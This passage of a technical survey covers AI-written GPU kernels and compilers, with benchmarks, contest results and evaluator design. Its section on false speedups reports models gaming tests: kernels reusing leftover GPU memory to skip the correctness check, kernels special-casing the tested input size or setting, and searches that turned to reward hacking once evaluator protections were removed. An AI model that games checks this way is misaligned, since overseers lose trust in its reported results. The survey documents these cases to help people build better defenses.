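One of the guided kernels, the DSA indexer, also had a fault. More extensive testing after the team submitted its entry showed that the indexer could fail in rare cases near the cutoff between the tokens it selects and those it leaves out. By default, the evaluator runs three random trials per workload, too few to find such cases reliably. Shui and colleagues identified a more conservative version as a fallback, but the 18.05x result is for the version that had passed only the evaluator's short test.

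A kernel that wins the contest is not automatically put into use. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), which presents the contest's evaluation framework, notes that integrating a promising kernel into a complete serving system can take extra engineering. The framework includes a tool that redirects FlashInfer's operations to the fastest validated kernel while an engine is running.

### Against the best attention kernels: AVO

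Attention is a much harder target, because experts have worked on it longer than on almost any other kernel. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent compete with FlashAttention-4 and the attention kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Engineers had spent months working on both by hand for Blackwell chips. At its best, FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of the B200's peak, so the roofline allows a further speedup of at most 1.41x in that case.

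The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, worked for seven days on B200 GPUs without human intervention. The researchers gave it programming guides, hardware documentation and existing kernels, including the FlashAttention-4 source code. They also gave it a scoring function that checked each kernel's output and measured its speed. A supervising mechanism suggested new directions when progress stalled. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions.

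FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN include some of the best GPU code in existence, and the final kernel beat both by small margins on causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. Without the causal restriction, it was 1.8% to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on long sequences, and the differences on shorter ones were within measurement noise.

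Chen and colleagues tested only the forward pass in 16-bit format, with one head size. They reported results on the same sequence lengths the agent had optimized for, so the kernel may have been overfitted. A follow-up test partly addresses this concern. The agent took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share stored data, and the new kernel was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN.

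#### How one of its optimizations saves time

The largest single gain that Chen and colleagues analyze came from removing a shortcut. Attention turns scores into weights by taking exponentials, which can overflow if a score is large. The kernel therefore subtracts the largest score first. But it processes the scores tile by tile and can't know the overall maximum in advance, so it keeps the largest score so far, m, and the weighted sum so far, O. When the next tile, with scores s_j and values v_j, raises the maximum from m to m′, the kernel computes:

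O′ = e^(m − m′) × O + Σ e^(s_j − m′) × v_j

If m is 5 and the largest value in the new tile is 8, the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(−3), or about 0.05. If the tile contains no new maximum, the factor is 1 and the multiplication changes nothing.

Version 19 of AVO's kernel skipped the multiplication when no thread needed it, so the threads in each group of 32 had to coordinate on every tile to check. Because the code could take two paths, the kernel also needed a slow memory barrier, which made threads wait for earlier memory operations to finish. Version 20 always multiplies, using a factor of 1 where nothing has changed. The extra arithmetic takes less time than the coordination did. All threads now follow the same path, so the agent could switch to a lighter barrier that only keeps memory operations in order.

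This change made the kernel 8.1% faster without causal masking. With causal masking, the gain was only 1.6%, because the agent kept the old check for tiles that are partly masked. Both gains are relative to AVO's previous version of the kernel, not to FlashAttention-4.

The agent later corrected a choice it had taken from expert code. It had divided the registers among groups of threads as FlashAttention-4 does, but a profile showed that one group was running out and spilling values to slower memory while another had plenty to spare. Moving a few registers to the group that was short improved performance by 2.1% without the causal restriction and had no measurable effect with it.

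#### The same agent on other kernels

Chen and colleagues also ran AVO on less heavily tuned operations. In the table, a speedup of 1.05x means 5% faster.

| Operation | Chip | Baseline | Search time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | B200 | cuDNN | 7 days | up to 1.035x |
| Triangle attention (used in AlphaFold) | B300 | NVIDIA's cuEquivariance | 7 days | about 1.05x |
| Grouped 4-bit matrix multiplication | B200 | OpenAI's Triton kernel | 24 hours | 1.10x |
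| Causal attention | B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 7 days | up to 1.105x |
| Sparse attention | B200 | MiniMax's official kernel | 24 hours | 1.49x |
| MoE layer, 8-bit | B200 | FlashInfer-Bench reference | 24 hours | 1.60x |
| GDN, forward pass | B300 | Flash Linear Attention | 7 days | up to 4.1x |

The agent's gains are smallest against NVIDIA's own libraries and largest on a newer operation that fewer experts have tuned. The agent's skill presumably varied little, so the difference probably reflects how well the existing code was tuned.

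In the MoE result, AVO reached 1.60x without human direction, close to the 1.62x that Baidu's guided agents reached on what appear to be the same 19 workloads. Baidu's autonomous search reached only 0.27x. The two teams average their timings differently, so the match is approximate, but it suggests that Baidu's autonomous result was weak more because of the search itself than because no expert was involved.

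### Implementing an expert's design and inventing one

An expert contributes both a kernel's design and the code that makes it fast. In *D2K-BENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the two. They chose 26 tasks from serving engines and specialized libraries, including vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention, and had five models write Triton kernels for them on B200 GPUs. Each model did every task twice, with the same tools and a limit of 350 turns. In one run it also received a description of the expert's design, covering the algorithm, data flow and low-level techniques, but not the expert's code.

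One task comes from Muon, an algorithm for training models, and applies five updates in a row to a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix. Each update multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which gives a smaller square matrix, and uses the result to change the large one. Doing this directly takes ten multiplications involving the large matrix. The expert's design combines several updates into one square matrix and applies that to the large matrix only twice. It needs four multiplications involving the large matrix, plus some between square matrices, which take less computation. Kernels with this kind of design can run faster than the hardware limit that SOL-ExecBench's method would calculate, because that method assumes that a kernel does the same arithmetic as the PyTorch version.

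Dividing each model's average score by the expert code's score gives its speed relative to the experts:

| Model | Without the design | With the design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 59% |

Claude Opus 4.8 could implement an expert's design almost as well as the expert, but it usually did not come up with an equally good design on its own. The two open-weight models remained far behind even when given the design, so their main difficulty was writing the code. GLM-5.3 improved with the design mostly because it failed one task instead of five, and each failure carries a fixed penalty. GPT-6 Astra beat the expert code without help and gained another 24% when given the design.

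A good written design did not guarantee a fast kernel. In a separate run, Li and colleagues had each model write a design, which another language model graded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra 73, although Astra's unguided kernels were about twice as fast as Sol's. When the researchers added the guidance one level at a time, most of Astra's gain came from the description of the algorithm. Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from guidance on low-level techniques than from guidance on data flow, which fits the view that they also needed help with execution.

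Astra's 115% does not prove that it invents better designs than experts do. Expert code in a serving engine usually has to handle many input sizes, while a model in this test could tune its code for the few sizes it would face. Many of the expert kernels also come from public projects, so a model may have learned the designs in training. The benchmark probably also overstates how much guidance helps on an average kernel, because Li and colleagues picked tasks in which a clever algorithm or data flow saves a lot of work.

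This comparison is still better evidence about the effect of expert guidance than the contest is, because both runs had the same tools and budget. Every model did better with an expert's ideas, including the one that beat the expert's code without them.

### Chips with less public code

All the results so far come from NVIDIA GPUs, which have more public code than other accelerators. A new or proprietary chip may have almost none. A model that has seen few examples of a chip's instructions and memory rules writes code that doesn't compile. It also has no expert kernel to start from, whereas AVO had one, and the chip's documentation may be incomplete.

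Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford lab, found that important details of how AMD's hardware avoids memory conflicts were undocumented. *HipKittens* (2025) adds that many AMD libraries are forks of NVIDIA ones, and that Triton's compiler handles registers poorly on AMD chips. Existing libraries were also uneven. For one attention operation used in training on AMD's MI355X, PyTorch's kernel reached 24% of the best known speed and the kernel in AMD's AITER library reached 30%. A weak library makes speedups look larger, so an agent that only matched the best known kernel for this operation would report a speedup of about 4x over PyTorch.

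*GEAK* (2025) describes an AMD agent that writes Triton kernels for the company's MI300X and MI250 GPUs. The agent runs each attempt, reflects on what went wrong and tries again. Triton is a sensible choice because its compiler handles many of the details that differ between chips, though the agent then depends on how good that compiler is.

Meta's advertising models run on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips, and an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one of these platforms. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a search system that cuts this to hours. The system uses models including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5. Public training data contains little about MTIA, so the system looks up the chip's constraints, optimization advice and code samples in a knowledge base and adds them to the model's prompt.

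Unlike most systems described here, KernelEvolve is in production, where it generates kernels for hundreds of models. Across Meta's production uses, its kernels were 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch baselines. The 17x speedup was for a normalization step on MTIA, where the existing code had probably received little tuning. KernelEvolve also produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on all three kinds of chip.

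Having a working kernel can matter more than how fast it is. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data. If one of them has no kernel for the accelerator, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate CPU servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a latency budget of less than 100. A single missing kernel can also delay the launch of a model on a new chip. In these cases, a correct kernel of average speed is very useful, and there is rarely expert code to compare it with because no expert has had time to write any.

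#### MaxKernel on Google's TPUs

AI-written kernels can be compared directly with expert code on TPUs as well as GPUs. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write kernels for Google's TPU v6e in Pallas, JAX's kernel language. Their knowledge base contained documentation and performance guides, but they deliberately left out hand-tuned kernels.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 operations from *JAXBench* (2026), with code from the XLA compiler as the baseline. When the model wrote 100 independent kernels for each operation, only 10 of the 50 operations got one that compiled. In a typical run with feedback from the compiler, tests and profiler, the model produced a correct kernel for 48. Five such runs in parallel covered all 50 and reached an average speedup of 1.62x, although 16 operations were no faster than XLA's version. A search that dropped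 weak candidates after two rounds did worse, at 1.48x. The researchers think this is because ambitious changes often need several rounds before they compile.

JAXBench includes kernels that experts tuned by hand for the eight of its operations that matter most in production, and these serve as an upper bound. Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 2.32x for MaxKernel on these eight, compared with 2.02x for the experts. But their results for the individual kernels average 2.69x and 2.43x, and they do not explain the discrepancy. MaxKernel leads by about 15% on the reported averages and 11% on the averages of the individual results.

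That lead depends on a single kernel. MaxKernel was faster than the experts on four operations, slower on three and level on one. On paged attention, which reads the KV cache in blocks, it reached a 6.74x speedup against the experts' 2.41x. Without that operation, the experts' average speedup is slightly higher, at 2.43x to MaxKernel's 2.36x. MaxKernel can fairly be described as about as good as the experts on average, which is a strong result for a system that had no expert kernels to copy.

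MaxKernel's worst result was for ragged paged attention, which lets a serving engine handle requests of different lengths in one batch. The expert kernel reached 4.65x and MaxKernel only 1.42x. MaxKernel was more useful for repairing version 3 of a ragged paged attention kernel, in which inputs with padding on the left could produce negative sizes and crash the program. It added instructions that keep the sizes in range, which stopped the crashes with almost no loss of speed.

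## False speedups and how they are caught

Every speedup described so far depends on an evaluator. If the evaluator has a flaw, one of the many candidates in a search will probably exploit it, score well and be kept. This form of reward hacking is common. Qu and colleagues report that NVIDIA rejected 14.5% of its own agent submissions to SOL-ExecBench as reward hacks. Other false speedups come from a slow baseline, careless timing or an average dominated by a few extreme cases, with no cheating involved.

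### Kernels that skip the work

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Sakana said the system produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers ran the published kernels and found that at least one was slower than PyTorch. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper.

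An evaluator is open to this kind of exploit if it runs the reference program first and leaves the result in GPU memory. A kernel that then allocates memory for its output may receive the same block, which already holds the right answer, and can return it without computing anything. Later figures for the system are modest. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists it with a geometric mean speedup of 1.21x on KernelBench's Level 2.

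Fixed test inputs allow a simpler trick. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but KernelBench tests it only on numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a kernel by GPT-5.5 that returned its input untouched whenever the input had the exact size used in the test, for a speedup of 374x. For any other size it ran a proper ReLU kernel, so the shortcut is unlikely to be a mistake.

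Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often a search ends up with code that works well only on its tests. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro. In each round, the model revised the best kernel so far, and the revision was kept if it scored higher on the visible settings. Gallego then ran the final kernel on a setting not used in the search. Of the 53 kernels that beat the starting code by at least 5% on the visible settings, 16 did not carry the gain over to the new setting. For two of those 16, the reason was that the hardware was already at its limit on the new setting.

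When the models cheated, which nobody had asked them to do, they usually wrote a fast branch for the measured setting and neglected the branch for everything else. On one cryptographic task, Opus 4.7 made the kernel 8.14 times as fast when a certain parameter was 2, the only value in the visible tests, but 10% slower than the starting code when it was 3. In two other cases, the neglected branch gave wrong answers.

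Code can overfit to a test without containing a branch that singles out the tested case. Opus 4.7 rewrote a subroutine shared by two modes of another kernel, and the tested mode became 2.10 times as fast. The untested mode, which used the subroutine 15 times per thread compared with three in the tested mode, ran out of registers and dropped to about a third of its original speed.

Gallego also shows that a search making k comparisons on the same N test cases can inflate a score by an amount on the order of √(k/N). For 100 comparisons on 10,000 cases, this is 0.1. For 100 comparisons on five cases, it is about 4.5, which exceeds the entire range of a score between 0 and 1 and so offers no protection.

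### A fairer baseline

*KernelBench-Verified*, published by researchers at Meta and Stanford in July 2026, measures how much of the apparent progress on KernelBench disappears under stricter rules. Seven models each wrote five kernels per task on H200 GPUs, without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted.

The change with the largest effect is turning on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline. KernelBench's programs use 32-bit numbers, and PyTorch by default multiplies matrices of such numbers on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic cores. TF32 mode, which takes one line of code to enable, uses the much faster matrix units and drops some digits that neural networks rarely need. If the baseline lacks that line, a kernel can show a large speedup just by calling NVIDIA's matrix library in TF32 mode, which any PyTorch user can do. Turning on TF32 made the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24%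 of the tasks.

The researchers also added hidden tests. Each kernel has to give the right answer on the original inputs and when the evaluator triples them, divides them by 100 or flips their sign. Flipping the sign exposes the ReLU trick. Changing the scale exposes weak numerical methods. For example, a GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which saves a pass over the data but loses precision when the two numbers are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and 0.236 on the tripled ones.

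With both the hidden tests and the new baseline, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, and none of the seven models averaged above 1x on any level. On Level 2, where matrix multiplication often takes most of the time, the new baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85x. On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered its average from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90x. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of all tasks.

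The 0.88x is harsh in that the prompt apparently did not tell the models that lower precision was acceptable, so a kernel that kept all 32 bits was compared with a lower-precision baseline. When the researchers asked for kernels in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units anyway, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3. Matrix multiplication takes less time in 16 bits, so the time that fusion saves on memory traffic is a larger share of the total. Large language models mostly run in 16 bits or fewer, so this result is more relevant to serving them. However, GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks in 16 bits, compared with 99% in 32.

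A kernel can also gain speed by using more memory. Of GPT-5.5's kernels, 28% had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. The model saved memory on 82% of the single operations but on only 36% of the complete model architectures. Sometimes the extra memory brought no speedup. Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to avoid a step that NVIDIA's library already handles with almost no overhead, and the result used 1.81 times the memory and ran at about a quarter of the speed. In a serving engine, a kernel that uses more memory leaves less for the KV cache, so a slightly faster kernel could reduce the number of requests the engine handles at once.

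### Timing and averaging

A search that keeps every small gain will also keep some that are only measurement noise. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent trying to match FlashAttention-3 on an H200 made this mistake, accepting candidates whose measured speedups were within timing noise.

A stable measurement can mislead too. Zeng and colleagues describe an AI-written convolution layer that was faster than the original when timed alone but slowed down the complete model. The new layer was more efficient at fetching inputs from main memory, which the standalone test required. In the complete model, the inputs were still in the chip's cache because the previous layer had just produced them, so more efficient fetching saved little time.

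The choice of average can change a reported speedup more than any of the problems above. Three KernelBench tasks always have an answer of zero because their operations cancel out. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, for speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. If a model achieved those speedups and only matched PyTorch on 97 other tasks, its arithmetic mean speedup would be 4.37x, its geometric mean 1.14x and its median 1x. *KernelBench-Verified* excludes the three tasks.

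Zeng and colleagues ran their system LLM4LLM with the model GLM-5 on the 100 tasks of KernelBench's Level 2, using an A100. The speedups had an arithmetic mean of 22.2x, a geometric mean of 2.7x and a median of 1.7x. Three quarters of the tasks had speedups of about 5.5x or less, so the fastest quarter must account for roughly 90% of the arithmetic mean. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the arithmetic mean was higher, at 28.0x, but the geometric mean was lower, at 2.5x, so which model ranks first depends on the average used. The system relied on the benchmark to detect exploits in these runs, and some of the extreme speedups may be false.

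Average speedups usually count only the correct kernels, so a model's average can rise even when it solves fewer tasks. When the Meta and Stanford researchers made the allowed error ten times smaller, the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x because the stricter test had mostly removed slow kernels.

### Workloads from a production cluster

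KernelBench gives a rare operation the same weight as one that runs all day. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, built a benchmark called Atrex-Bench from what Alibaba's serving clusters actually run. They collected 1,303 profiles on a fleet of more than 10,000 accelerators and chose 30 operations with 440 input shapes. The score weights each operation by its share of the computing time:

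score = Σ w_i × (shortest time the roofline allows / the kernel's time)

An operation's ratio is the median over its correct shapes, or zero if no shape is correct. One attention operation has a weight of 36%, and the top five operations together have 64%.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six agents, at 10.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.9%, and the other four scored between 1.2% and 4.7%. The agents did much better on memory-limited operations than on arithmetic-limited ones, which include the most heavily weighted operations. Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the roofline on memory-limited operations and 0.9% on arithmetic-limited ones.

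These scores look worse than they are. The tests ran mainly on a non-NVIDIA accelerator, and the agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language almost absent from their training data, which Yang and colleagues chose to test whether the models could learn something new. The roofline is also far above what Alibaba's own kernels achieve. When GPT-5.5's kernels were correct, they typically reached 13% of the roofline and 85% of the deployed kernel's speed, which implies that the deployed kernels reach very roughly 15% of the roofline. Even so, no agent beat the deployed kernel on the typical operation, although Opus 4.7 came within 1%.

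The benchmark also records how much of its running time a submission spends in FlyDSL code. Qwen3.7-Max's submissions gave correct answers for 85% of the shapes but spent only 44% of their running time in FlyDSL, because many of them called PyTorch or the vendor's ready-made kernels. Calling a good library is often sensible engineering, but it doesn't show that the model can write the kernel.

### Slow repairs and unfamiliar input sizes

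A model asked to fix a broken kernel can similarly pass the tests by replacing the optimized code with something simple and slow. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) identified this failure in *CUDABeaver* and call it "repair by degeneration". They gave seven models 213 failed CUDA programs, each with its error messages, and allowed five attempts at a repair.

GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the programs when any correct version counted. When the repaired program also had to be 1.5 times as fast as a reference version, the figure fell to 15.5%. Not all of that drop is degeneration, since the highest threshold requires an improvement as well as a repair. About a third of the repairs that took more than one attempt ran slower than the reference, which is more direct evidence of degeneration. A maintainer may accept such a repair as a stopgap, but a test suite that checks only the output would not reveal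 the lost speed.

Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, tested whether kernels still work on input sizes the agent has never seen. Their benchmark has 196 tasks for AMD's MI300X. In most, the agent improves an existing kernel in Triton or in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. In 24 of them, it writes a HIP kernel from a PyTorch program. They define the gap as:

gap = (speedup on visible sizes − speedup on new sizes) / speedup on visible sizes

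A kernel with a speedup of 4x on the visible sizes and 3x on new ones has a gap of 25%. Improvements to existing kernels mostly carried over to new sizes. Kernels written from scratch often produced wrong results on new sizes, even though each task had shown the agent several sizes. An existing kernel presumably contains the logic for general sizes, while an agent starting from scratch has to work it out.

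Researchers disagree on whether hard-coding a size is a fault. *KernelBench-Verified* leaves sizes unchanged in its hidden tests because a fixed size lets the compiler unroll loops and keep values in registers. Databricks' specialized kernels depend on the same optimizations. Hard-coding is safe if the program checks the size and falls back to general code when the size does not match. Without that check, a change in the workload can produce wrong answers with no error message.

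In a blog post on a subset of the AMD tasks, Younesian and colleagues report medians as well as averages. On 20 HIP kernels, AMD's own agent, GEAKv3, had a higher average speedup than Claude Code with Opus 4.6 (9.04x versus 6.08x), but their medians were nearly the same (3.03x and 3.05x). On four tasks from rocPRIM, a library that AMD has already tuned heavily, the best average speedup was 1.20x.

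### Why the same models win contests

The University of Washington team that won three awards at the MLSys contest used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *KernelBench-Verified*, those models averaged 0.88x and 0.57x. The difference in results must come from how people used the models and which baselines they compared them against.

| Result | Model | Effort | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
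| *KernelBench-Verified* | GPT-5.5 | five attempts, no feedback | PyTorch with TF32 | 0.88x |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | one agent, unfamiliar language | deployed kernels | 0.85x |
| AVO, causal attention | Claude Opus 4.6 | seven days of search | cuDNN | up to 1.035x |
| Baidu's contest entry | GPT and Claude models | search with expert guidance | FlashInfer | 1.12x to 29.68x |

Search alone can raise measured speedups substantially. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on Level 2, single attempts by GPT-5.4 had a geometric mean speedup of 0.56x. The best of ten attempts reached 1.23x, and 15 attempts with feedback and occasional fresh starts reached 2.15x, although exploits may have inflated the last figure. Contest teams can search for much longer, and had 13 weeks for five kernels according to *FastKernels* (2026).

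Expert knowledge helps too. Yang and colleagues gave an agent a library of reference kernels and optimization advice, which in a case study raised the performance of a strong model's kernels from 28% to 42% of the roofline. They beat the deployed kernels on both attention operations tested. *KernelArc* (2026) describes a "deliberately favorable" experiment in which an agent had eight hours and a human-designed playbook for one size of matrix multiplication. It explicitly does not treat the result as evidence that generated kernels generally beat vendor libraries.

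Results also depend on the operation, as AVO showed. KernelBench contains many ordinary matrix multiplications, which NVIDIA has tuned for years, while the contest used newer operations such as sparse attention. The low scores also come from models that were current in spring 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten expert code in *D2K-BENCH*, on average, without seeing the experts' designs. The benchmarks' warnings about evaluators still apply to newer models, since a more capable model may also be better at finding their flaws.

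Gains on single kernels can shrink when the kernels are combined. *FastKernels* reports that four agents beat production kernels by 1.6x to 6.6x. But when the researchers assembled larger modules entirely from generated parts, 26 of the 71 winning modules gave wrong answers. Some of these failures may come from small errors that each part's test allows but that add up across the module.

### What each defense misses

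Hidden inputs are the easiest defense and catch most of the crude tricks, but they have to stay hidden. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a fast branch for that case and passed. When Gallego removed the hints and repeated the search, all four shortcuts of this kind disappeared. Kernels also need to be timed on the hidden inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* checks only correctness on them, so it would miss a kernel that is correct everywhere but fast only on the visible inputs.

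To limit noise and interference, Atrex-Bench verifies that the chip's clock speed is locked, clears the cache before each run and times each shape in a separate process. But clearing the cache recreates the conditions under which the convolution layer looked fast, so a repeatable timing may still be unrepresentative. Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach matters even more. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), two of three kernel searches turned to reward hacking after the researchers removed the protective layer around the evaluator.

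Numerical audits vary the size and sign of the inputs and compare errors, rather than only recording whether a kernel passes. They can miss mistakes when the output condenses a lot of data. Kimi K2.6 wrote a loss function that matched predictions with the wrong labels and ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. The output was a single average over about a billion random entries, so the mistake barely changed it, and the kernel passed all four hidden tests. Two language models caught it when they reviewed the source code of 453 kernels that had passed the tests and beaten the baseline. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers judged four of those to be real hacks. The models disagreed about 42 others, so a person still needs to settle the disputes.

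A formal proof could cover every input, which no test can. Proofs work best for integer code, where the fast and slow versions must agree exactly. With floating-point numbers, even reordering additions can change the rounding, so a proof has to bound the error or assume exact arithmetic. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would not have caught GPT-5.5's faulty variance formula, which is algebraically correct. A proof about source code also doesn't cover a compiler that later changes the precision, as XLA did in Anthropic's 2025 fault. Nor would a proof rule out the kernels that return zeros for the three KernelBench tasks, because zero is the correct output.

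Running the kernel inside the complete model catches some errors that the other checks miss. Zeng and colleagues describe kernels that read beyond the end of their input. In a standalone test the neighboring memory happened to be readable, but in the full model the same read could crash the program. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, the agent's kernels had to produce exactly the same tokens as FlashAttention-3 inside vLLM, and each promising kernel also went through a timed comparison there. Such tests take much longer than timing one kernel, so a search can run them only on its best candidates. They also cover only the models and requests included in them.

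## Compilers tuned, written or replaced by AI

A kernel only has to match the reference program for one operation. A compiler has to translate programs that its developers have never seen, so its requirement is much broader:

C(p)(x) ≈ p(x) for every valid program p and every input x

A mistake in a compiler can affect any program that triggers it, whereas one in a kernel affects a single operation. The program's developers will probably look for the bug in their own code first.

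Most compilers work in stages. The front end reads the source code and turns it into an intermediate representation (IR), a form that is easier to analyze. A series of passes then rewrites the IR, each making one kind of change, such as deleting a calculation whose result the program never uses. The back end chooses machine instructions and decides which values to keep in registers. LLVM, an open-source toolkit, supplies the passes and back ends for many languages, including C and C++. Triton's compiler translates code through several IRs into PTX, NVIDIA's assembly language for GPUs.

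If an AI system only chooses among compiler passes that preserve the program's meaning, a bad choice makes the program run slower or take up more space, but if the system writes the translation itself, the program may give wrong answers.

### Choosing the order of passes

The order of passes matters because each pass changes the code that the next one works on. For example, copying a small function into the place that calls it may reveal that a condition is always true, and a later pass can then delete the code for the other case. If the deleting pass runs first, that code stays in. LLVM comes with preset sequences, including -O3 for speed and -Oz for the smallest code, but no preset is best for every program. With 124 passes to choose from, there are more than 10^20 sequences of ten.

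Meta's LLM Compiler, released in 2024, was an early language model for compiler optimization, trained on LLVM's IR and assembly code. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) group it with systems that steer an existing compiler, and note that these generally have to find a new sequence of optimizations for each program.

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AwareCompiler*, trained small Qwen models as agents that choose sequences of compiler passes. The model sees statistics about the program, such as its number of branches and memory instructions. It can consult a knowledge base of sequences that worked on similar code, sequences that made things worse, and passes that conflict or depend on one another. It then proposes a sequence. Training began with about 2,000 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning on about 15,000 more, with rewards for valid answers and smaller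 code.

Across seven benchmark suites, the best version of AwareCompiler cut the number of IR instructions by 30.03% on average, a negligible improvement over the 29.98% achieved by the -Oz preset, which uses no AI. The two larger versions did worse than -Oz, at 27.86% and 29.47%. Lin and colleagues report that AwareCompiler significantly outperforms existing methods, which is true when it is compared with the general-purpose models they tested. The best of these reached 26.96%, and GPT-5 reached 12.91%.

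On two of the suites, the best version's result equals that of -Oz to two decimal places, so it may often have ended up with the preset or something equivalent. *Compiler-R1* (2025) gives an example of this from a similar agent. The agent's first sequence produced code 2.6% larger than -Oz did, a search tool found nothing better, and the agent gave -Oz as its answer. Better sequences do exist for some programs, and one of AwareCompiler's training examples beats -Oz by 17.72%. But -Oz is already good enough that finding them makes little difference to the average.

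### Writing the compiler's decision rules

Many compiler passes contain a heuristic that determines when to apply them. If an AI system improves the heuristic, every program compiled afterwards benefits, and no model has to run during compilation. Magellan, from Google, Google DeepMind and Cornell University, uses AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search to rewrite these heuristics in LLVM's C++ code.

Its main test was inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This avoids the call and may allow further simplifications, but the copies take up space. Choosing the best set of calls to inline is NP-hard, so compilers use heuristics, and LLVM's reflects decades of manual work. LLVM first checks that inlining a call is legal, and the heuristic then determines whether to do it. A bad heuristic can therefore make a program large or slow, but not incorrect unless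 an unusual pattern of inlining exposes a bug in another LLVM pass.

The search began with a rule that never inlined anything, and after a day and a half it had found one that made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own heuristic did. The new rule inlines functions that the program calls only once, which removes both the call and the original function. It has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison may favor the new rule, since a rule that also had to account for speed might be longer.

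The search was much faster when the language model wrote only the logic and a conventional tuning program set the numerical thresholds. The share of candidates that failed to work fell from over 65% to 13%, and the search passed a 5% size reduction in about five hours. On more than ten other production programs that were not used in the search, the rule reduced size by 8.79% on average, slightly more than the 8.52% achieved by a neural network that Google had trained for the same decision. Google can read and edit the new rule like any other code, which is hard to do with a neural network.

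Improving speed was harder. Starting from the rule that never inlines, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a rule that was still 2.4% worse than LLVM's after 60 rounds. Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same rule, took about a week to match LLVM's. It beat LLVM's by 0.61% when the researchers started it from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule. They measured this on a single program, LLVM's C compiler, but that program was already built with LLVM's strongest optimization settings.

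LLVM's register allocator uses an intricate rule to decide which values to handle first. Magellan's search settled on giving every value the same priority, which came within 0.15% of LLVM's rule on a large production program. Chen and colleagues describe this as matching the human design, but it also means that the intricate rule contributed almost nothing on that program.

### Writing new passes

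Magellan's heuristics decide when to apply a transformation that engineers wrote. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PassNet*, asked models to write the transformation too. They define a pass as a pair (M, R), where M finds a pattern in the IR and R replaces it with something faster. The pass is valid for a program graph G if

error(G(x), R(G)(x)) ≤ t for every input x

where R(G) is the rewritten graph and t is the allowed error.

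TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, does badly on uncommon combinations of operations. When Liu and colleagues ran it on 9,526 pieces of real models, 43% became slower overall. But about 10,000 pieces contained only 1,025 distinct structures, so a manageable number of new compiler passes could cover many models.

The benchmark has 200 tasks, each a group of program pieces with the same sequence of operations but different sizes and number formats. One compiler pass must handle the whole group, so a model can't write code for only one size. On individual pieces, models reached up to 3 times TorchInductor's speed. In the overall score, which penalizes wrong answers and slowdowns, the best model was 37% behind TorchInductor, even though the benchmark consists of uncommon patterns that TorchInductor handles poorly.

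Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lack consistency rather than capability. If so, a compiler could still use the good passes by timing each one and keeping its normal method wherever the new pass is slower. A pass that gives wrong answers on untested programs is a more serious problem, because the compiler would apply it automatically wherever the pattern it targets appears.

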